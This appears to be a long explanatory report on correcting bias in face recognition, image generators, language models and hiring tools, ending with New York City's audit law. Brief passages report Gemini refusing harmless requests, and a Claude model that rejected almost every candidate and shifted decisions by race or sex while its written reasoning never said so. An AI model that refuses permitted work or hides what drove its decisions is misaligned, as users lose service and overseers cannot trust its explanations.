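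Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, tested whether ordinary steps such as balancing the data or filling in missing values also make models fairer. They found significant improvements in finance and none in economics, and concluded that the right choice depends on the field. But they used only one data set per field and ran 45 experiments in all, one for each combination of data set and technique, plus five without any technique. The finance data set was the German credit file, so the improvement there may reflect chance differences among 1,000 people more than anything about lending.

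## Image systems: adding missing faces and changing who is depicted

Doubtful labels make it hard to tell whether a correction has made a model more accurate. Software that analyses photographs of faces largely avoids this problem. Two passport photos either show the same person or they don't, so if the software makes more mistakes about one group, its developer can add photos of that group without misrepresenting anyone. But when someone asks an image generator for a picture of a chief executive, there is no single correct answer, so people can disagree about what an unbiased generator should produce.

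### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. The standard test collections contained few people with dark skin. In IJB-A, a US government collection, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could misclassify all of them and still be more than 95% accurate.

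Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale. The programs were 88% to 94% accurate overall, but they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test and accounted for at least 61% of each program's mistakes. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures add up only if the rate is the share of each group that the software misclassified.)

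Buolamwini and Gebru conclude that photo quality does not fully explain the errors. Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the Nordic ones, but the South African ones had comparable resolution and included many people with lighter skin. On the South African portraits, Microsoft's program was right about every man and every lighter-skinned woman but wrong about 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin colour may not be the direct cause, because it may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

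### What the companies changed

All three companies released new versions within seven months of seeing the results. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

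The three original companies' error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, and their overall accuracy rose, so there was no levelling down. Unlike the lender's two credit bands, a clear portrait usually contains enough information to classify the person correctly, so the software could improve for one group without getting worse for another.

IBM itself reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%. It had counted only predictions in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas the repeat audit counted all of them.

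It is less clear how much of the improvement came from new data. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, started collecting more photos with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. IBM and Kairos also emphasised data. New photos probably helped a lot, but Microsoft made its changes together, and outsiders could not inspect the training sets. To separate the effects, a company would have to train its new classifier on the old photos and compare the results.

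The poor results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that public criticism pushed the other three companies to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. No law required the audit, though some places now require tests for hiring tools.

Adding accurate photos can wrong the people in them, even though it does not distort the data. IBM built its Diversity in Faces data set from photos on Flickr, and the people who uploaded them had not agreed to their use in facial recognition.

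### Matching faces in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the government's main tests of face software, but its gender-classification report dates from 2015. NIST's recent tests cover other tasks, such as matching faces and estimating age, so they don't show whether the gaps reported in *Gender Shades* have closed across the industry.

Face-matching software can miss a match between two photos of the same person, or it can falsely match photos of two different people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on the photo. Poor lighting on dark skin, for example, can make them more common, and better photography would help. False match rates vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, and one possible cause is that the training data include too few people from some groups.

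*Face Recognition*, a June NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy but still finds large differences in false matches. One algorithm compared photos of different men aged 20 to 35, using the same cut-off for everyone. It wrongly matched them in about one in 24,000 comparisons when both men came from Poland and about one in 1,550 when both came from Ghana.

Police who use this algorithm to compare a photo of a young man with photos of 10,000 other young men from the same country should expect about 0.4 false matches if the country is Poland and about 6 if it is Ghana. A stricter cut-off would reduce both numbers but also miss more true matches. These figures come from a single algorithm, and the gap may be smaller for others. In age estimation, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both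 average errors and differences between groups are falling among the newest algorithms.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. It recommends more balanced training data but says this is unlikely to remove the accuracy gaps between groups soon. Developers often take millions of photos from the internet without knowing who is in them, and it is unclear whether they should balance the data by race, skin tone or something else. The report also calls for stricter rules on how police use the results. More training data cannot supply details missing from a photo, and one man spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy photo of someone in a hood whose face was partly hidden.

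### How a filter made women rarer

In its 2018 announcement, Microsoft contrasted missing faces with a harder problem, in which a web search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of men when women ran fewer than 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Adding pictures of female chief executives would change what the search engine shows, for reasons that people may or may not accept, without correcting a mistake about who runs those companies.

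Image generators, which produce pictures from a written prompt, have the same problem. Developers can also introduce bias of their own, which is easier to define and correct. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes one such case. The company trained its 2022 generator on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after using automatic filters to remove violent and sexual ones. It set the filters to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant many false alarms. They removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless.

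To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of an earlier generator on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". OpenAI suggested that the original data might show women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that the filters might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both explanations.

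OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the images that remained. It trained a classifier to look at an image and estimate whether it came from the full data or the filtered data, and then gave each remaining image this weight:

weight = P(full data | image) / P(filtered data | image)

Suppose the full data contain 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women, and the filter leaves 940 of men and 860 of women. Women make up 50% of the full data and 47.8% of the filtered data, so each picture of a woman gets a weight of 50/47.8, or about 1.05. Each picture of a man gets 50/52.2, or about 0.96. Each group then counts as 900 pictures, which restores the original balance.

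A classifier that predicted the filter's decisions perfectly would give every remaining image the same weight, because all of them had passed the filter, and so would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad types of image but not predict exactly which ones the filter would remove. Extra weight on a remaining picture of a woman could then make up for similar pictures that the filter had removed. No weight could make up for a type of picture that the filter had removed completely, just as none could for people whom police never search.

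After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" in captions were only about 1%, in opposite directions. OpenAI also found that the retrained generator behaved much more like the one trained on the full data, but it did not publish counts of men and women in the generated pictures. The caption figures show that the weights rebalanced the training data, but they are weaker evidence about the generator's output than those counts would have been.

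OpenAI aimed only to undo the filter's effect, not to correct the bias in the original images, which it called a difficult and partly social problem. A generator that matched the full data perfectly would still have shown more male than female chief executives. The case is a good example of data repair with a clear standard, because OpenAI had the original data and could measure how far the filter had changed them.

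### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app, but within three weeks it had to stop the app from producing pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported widespread anger about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

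Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature used Imagen 2, an existing model that Google had tuned for the app. Because people all over the world use Gemini, Google wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

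In explaining this episode, which critics of data repair often cite, Google did not say that it had altered Imagen 2's training data. It intervened later, when it tuned the Gemini feature. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning involved further training on chosen examples, instructions that the app added to users' prompts, both, or something else. Any further training may have used examples chosen to show a range of people, but that would still differ from changing the original training data.

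The episode is therefore poor evidence about data repair, though a crude repair could have had the same result. If a developer reweighted its images so that every ethnic group appeared equally often under every type of caption, including captions about German soldiers in 1943, its generator would probably produce similar pictures. In both cases, the mistake would be applying one rule to all prompts, even when the facts determine who should appear.

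### How much accuracy does diversity cost?

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem using 756 cases, each naming a historical event, a type of participant, and the racial groups or sexes that took part. A language model proposed the events and filled in the facts from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the facts correct.

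The researchers asked two generators, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, to draw the participants in events, with and without an instruction to show diverse people. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two sexes. If only White people took part in an event and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian faces, the picture is correct for five of the seven racial groups, or 71%, and shows two groups too many.

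The paper's headline result is that the diversity instructions increased the departure from the true level of diversity by 182%, the average of a 57% increase for race and a 307% increase for sex in DALL·E 3's pictures. The increase for sex is so large mainly because the departure was small to begin with. One row of DALL·E 3's results for sex is also identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which suggests a copying error. The results for race are easier to interpret. The table averages DALL·E 3's results over two wordings of the diversity instruction.

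| Prompt given to DALL·E 3 | Racial groups correctly shown or left out | Average number of racial groups too many |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| Diversity instruction, with step-by-step reasoning by a language model | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Diversity instruction, with facts recalled by a language model | 63.5% | 1.7 |
| Diversity instruction, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 1.0 |

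The instruction made the pictures less accurate, but they were not very accurate without it. Some of the apparent errors may come from the software that sorted the faces, since one misclassified face can add a racial group to the count. Accuracy also did not always fall when the instruction increased racial diversity. It fell in 64% of those cases.

### Looking up the facts first

The last two rows of the table show the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose, "fact-augmented intervention". Before the image is generated, a language model works out who took part in the event, either from memory or from Wikipedia, and adds this to the prompt. Using Wikipedia made the pictures more accurate than giving no diversity instruction. For race, using facts from the language model's memory was no more accurate than asking it to reason step by step. With reasoning alone, the language model sometimes correctly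 identified that only men had taken part, then planned how to add women because the instruction asked for diversity.

The Wikipedia method had an advantage in this test because Wan and colleagues used the same kind of Wikipedia search to decide the correct answers. An error in an article could have made both the picture and the answer key wrong in the same way. The result still supports looking up the facts before adding diversity, but the method's accuracy might be lower against an answer key from historians.

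*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) tested image generators for both too little and too much diversity. The generators still often showed too narrow a range of people, and many methods for widening that range also added diversity to historical or culturally specific scenes where it made no sense. Adobe's Firefly, for instance, produced more diverse images but often ignored the context. Rewriting prompts worked better when a language model first analyzed the context, then chose characteristics to suit it. Generators also tended to do better when a prompt stated people's characteristics, which may help explain why rewriting works.

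These methods apply the distinction that Raghavan drew after the Gemini episode. The historical record determines who should appear in a requested image of the American Founding Fathers, but if someone asks for a person walking a dog, the generator can vary the person without contradicting any fact. The developer still has to decide how much variety to show.

### What should a generator match?

Recent image generators often show a narrow range of people when a prompt doesn't specify who to depict. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), all the generators tested showed too many people under 40, and most showed too many who appeared to be White. Chinese generators had similar defaults to Western ones. Differences between models from the same region were often larger than differences between regions, which suggests that developers' design and training choices matter more than where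 a model comes from.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated pictures with US census data, using prompts that name an occupation, a surname or a place. Google's Imagen 4 Fast generated 20% too many White people for occupations, and too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. This later Imagen model therefore erred in the opposite direction from Gemini in 2024. This does not show that Google reversed its policy, because the Gemini pictures came from an app with its own tuning.

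The census is a reasonable standard for a picture of an American software developer, and the generators came fairly close to it for that occupation. The census is a worse standard for users in India or Nigeria, who may not have an American in mind. Both studies also had to judge race from the appearance of generated people, who have no self-reported race to check those judgements against.

Even within one country, a developer can look up the share of women in a job but cannot know whether a user wants pictures that match it unless the prompt says so. If a user in 2018 had asked for 100 pictures of Fortune 500 chief executives, matching the actual share would have meant showing fewer than five women, while equal representation would have meant showing 50. Matching the actual share would have been right for an illustration of who ran those companies that year, but equal representation might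 have been better for a careers leaflet meant to encourage girls.

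## Language models: filtering the text or correcting the trained model

Developers of language models face much the same choice as the makers of image generators. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in billions of words of text, much of it from the internet and some of it abusive. Developers can filter out the abusive text before training, which is a form of data repair, or leave some of it in and correct the model later. Filtering can also remove text by and about the groups it is meant to protect, and some evidence suggests that a model trained on some abusive text is easier to correct.

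### How filters choose what to remove

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, leaves out every page containing a word on a public blocklist, which was originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used software to estimate each page's dialect and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Less than a third of the removed pages belonged to groups of largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, science or law.

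But the blocklist was not the main reason African American English is rare in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the pages, and restoring everything the blocklist removed would raise that only to about 0.11%. The software used to identify the dialect was also trained on tweets, so it may miss some African American English on ordinary web pages.

Other filters score text with a classifier. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. People labelled online comments as toxic if they were, for example, obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group. The classifier learned from those labels to score text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). A developer picks a cut-off, usually between 0.3 and 0.9, and discards any text that scores above it.

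A filter like this can inherit bias from its own training data. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two causes. The first is label bias, because labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. The second is that many abusive comments attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity even if every label is correct.

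Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making an existing model, GPT-2, less toxic, rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. All four relied on labels of this kind. One method made the model 2.1 times worse, as measured by perplexity, at predicting harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times worse at predicting those that mentioned minority groups. GPT-2 dates from 2019, but any filter that learns from similar labels could have the same problem.

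### What filtering costs

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of filtering by pretraining 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the full data.

| Text removed, by toxicity score | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
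| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering made the models worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to anyone using them to moderate a website. But the loss was small except with the strictest filter, and a developer might accept a 2% loss to cut toxic output by a third. With the strictest filter, most of the loss came from two sets of deliberately difficult examples. Having less training text may explain some of the loss, but not all, because removing the *least* toxic text made models better at the task.

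The figures for toxic output are less certain than they look, because Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the models' output. If it misclassifies African American English as abuse, a model that has stopped producing the dialect will seem less toxic. Lenders have the same problem when they test a model on labels with the same bias as its training data.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

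Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge pretraining data by how the model behaves after correction. In their view, a model needs a clear internal concept of toxicity before anyone can suppress it cleanly.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

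Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1. If the vectors for toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of medicine, so the model may lose some of its ability to discuss illness. If they overlap by 0.1, removing toxicity barely affects medicine.

In a tiny model that had to learn 12 patterns with only four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Their entanglement fell towards the average as they became more common. Li and colleagues reasoned that toxicity might be badly entangled in models trained on clean text, which contains little of it.

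They then pretrained models with about a billion parameters, using the Olmo-1B design. Each model received the same amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of its data. To see how well the models represented toxicity, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless text using the activations of each attention head, a small component of the model. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the one with none. More heads also had highly accurate probes, which matters because the correction adjusts only 30 heads. These results fit the theory, but the average improvement is small, and Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the tiny model.

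The main correction was *steering*, which shifts the activations of those 30 heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with one whose data was 10% 4chan, the share that worked best with steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better there too.

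| Pretraining data and correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no correction | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no correction | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, instruction in the prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
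| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering of both models, it was less toxic and predicted ordinary text almost as well. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity on ToxiGen but made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering (2.85 against 2.88). The 4chan model was then far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, so the benefit of the 4chan data depends partly on the test.

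Li and colleagues also tried two common kinds of further training. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model, and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7. The two models' losses differed little. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, their toxicity scores differed by only about two points on each test.

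The 4chan text did little harm to general ability. Before any correction, models trained on the same total amount of text scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The model trained on 20% 4chan text scored highest.

Li and colleagues overstate their results when they call them a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, because they tested only small models trained on about 20 to 26 billion words and word fragments. The results do show that removing toxic text can make a model harder to correct. But keeping the text helps only while the correction stays in place. If a company publishes its model's weights, users can switch off the steering, which leaves them with a more toxic model than if the company had filtered the data.

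### Newer evidence on filtering

Two papers from January 2026 are relevant to this result, though neither repeats the experiment with a larger model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how text about AI affects models trained on it, and reports a similar pattern. Models trained on examples of AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations had better tendencies than models trained without any examples of such situations. The paper still supports filtering for some purposes, such as removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

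*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports better results for filtering. Its experiments removed medical content from the training data, either as whole documents or as individual tokens (words and parts of words). The resulting models were only slightly worse at recognising medical text than models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap shrank as models grew. Removing tokens also made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, whereas removing whole documents made this harder, and those models also refused ordinary requests.

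The paper suggests that toxicity may be different because most words in an abusive sentence also appear in harmless ones. A model trained without medical text can still distinguish medical words because they are unfamiliar, but a model trained without abusive text has little basis for distinguishing abuse. Filtering may therefore work better for removing a subject than for removing an attitude.

### Prejudice against a dialect

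After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human feedback, so that it learns to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) that this can remove openly racist statements without removing prejudice against people who speak African American English.

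Researchers gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. In one test, each pair of tweets had the same meaning, such as "cus they be feelin too real" and "because they feel too real". The models completed a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like, and the researchers compared the probabilities of different adjectives.

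When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly favoured the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The researchers also asked 12 versions of five models to make decisions based only on the tweets. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The trials were unrealistic, but a company might use applicants' social media posts to screen them.

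The link with jobs might partly reflect a real inequality, since Hofmann and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of African American English earn less than other African Americans. The convictions have no such explanation, because how someone describes a bad dream is not evidence of a crime. The researchers also found that a general dislike of dialects or of nonstandard English could not adequately explain their results.

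To examine the effect of human feedback, one study compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, and rated each model's adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Adjectives linked to | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

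The change in the second row was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback can widen the gap between open and hidden prejudice, but it did so by improving the models' open statements, not by measurably worsening the hidden prejudice. They attribute the wider gap to the people who design filters and rate answers, who know what open racism looks like but often miss its subtler forms. This comparison involves only one pair of models.

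The rating process may itself disadvantage African American English. Developers train language models using reward models, which predict the ratings people would give. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often rated it lower.

The dialect still affects how models behave, though it is less clear whether the prejudice remains. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that recent Gemini and GPT models can recognise features of the dialect but overwhelmingly reply in mainstream English. Such replies may make some users feel unwelcome, but they don't show whether the models are prejudiced. Some people might also dislike a machine that imitated the way they speak.

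### Hiring decisions with realistic details

A company that uses someone else's model can't change its training, but it can tell the model to be fair. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked well for hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that they often stopped working when the hiring task was more realistic.

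Researchers gave models real résumés from IT workers, changing only the name to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. This test doesn't require labels showing who would do the job better, because two résumés that differ only in the name should get the same answer. Each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In the simple version of the test, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models.

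The researchers then added the name of a company, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to explain their reasoning before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.)

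Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's page made little difference, although they had seemed a likely cause. The models' explanations did not account for the gaps either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

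This bias runs in the opposite direction from the one Hofmann and colleagues found. Models might overcorrect when a group is named openly, but that would not fully explain the difference, because the bias also appeared when race was only implied. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of an alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An employer who tested a model only by changing names could conclude that it favours Black applicants and miss a penalty for those who write in African American English.

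### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to change how the model represents race and sex while it reads a résumé. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they compared a model's average activations for Black and White people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. They then changed each activation v to

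v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average position is 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, the edit sets every activation's position to 2. Later steps cannot then use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer of the model and for every word. They chose the midpoint instead of zero because setting the position to zero badly damaged some models.

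The edit kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when only the college suggested the candidate's race, even though the researchers hadn't used colleges to find the direction. MMLU scores fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies a related technique, activation steering, to dialect bias.

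This is good evidence that internal editing can be more reliable than a warning in the prompt. But editing requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses a closed model can't do it unless the developer offers it. The tests also covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

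### When a model should treat groups differently

Treating everyone alike is right when comparing identical résumés but wrong in some other cases. A synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates, and a shop that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such cases *difference awareness*. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and classified 32 as rewarding a model for ignoring group differences.

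They wrote eight new tests with 2,000 questions each. Four of the tests are about facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation or what American law allows. The other four depend on values, such as whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit an under-represented group. In each test, half of the questions require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them alike.

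Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups, so its difference awareness is 60%. If it also wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the 1,000 questions that don't, its *contextual awareness* is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. A model needs a high score on both. One that always distinguished between groups could score 100% for difference awareness, but its contextual awareness would then be only 50%.

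Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on two popular fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Models have improved greatly since then, so current models might do better.

The researchers then used four prompts from earlier studies to tell three of the larger models to be unbiased. Difference awareness fell in almost every test, especially in those about values. Some models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was a test about which religious groups could seek asylum.

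One of the prompts told the model to answer as if it did not know anyone's protected characteristics, so a wrong answer may show obedience more than a loss of knowledge. But another prompt asked only for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, as an ordinary user might. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness in the tests about values, but they generally also made models distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

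The results for factual questions are the most convincing, because they don't depend on the researchers' values. On questions about values, someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some of the answers the researchers count as correct. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the tests that suit their purpose. They suggest letting the model look up the answers to factual questions, much as Wan and colleagues did for historical pictures. Questions about values require someone to specify when groups should be treated differently.

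Wang and colleagues could compare five models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions scored better on both measures, so the results don't show that all training after pretraining makes models ignore differences.

Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their edit reduces difference awareness. It might, because it makes race and sex harder for the model to use in any task. An employer could limit that risk by applying the edit only when the model screens résumés, and not when it answers questions about discrimination law.

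## Audits of hiring tools and the law on testing for bias

Correcting the model instead of the biased records it learns from is defensible only if someone checks the resulting decisions. Since July 2023, New York City has required such a check for some hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city's law as the world's first to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The published audits are few and hard to interpret. A large study has since found that a hiring tool can look fair overall while disadvantaging Black and Asian applicants for particular jobs.

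### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

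The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a résumé score and a recruiter's opinion doesn't need an audit.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

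In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of *adverse impact*. A ratio that low can justify an investigation but does not prove the employer broke the law.

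The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The result can differ a lot from the ratio of selection rates if the employer uses a different cutoff. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but 14% of the men and 6% of the women are in the top tenth. The audit would report a ratio of 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would select women at 0.43 times the rate of men.

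Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might then cite the figure in a lawsuit under another law.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Many of the companies without audits may not have needed one. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

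About 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex.

The city allows audits to use invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the scores could not show how the tool treats anyone.

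A more common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the impact ratios. The city's example leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 of 640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 66%, higher than the rate for White applicants.

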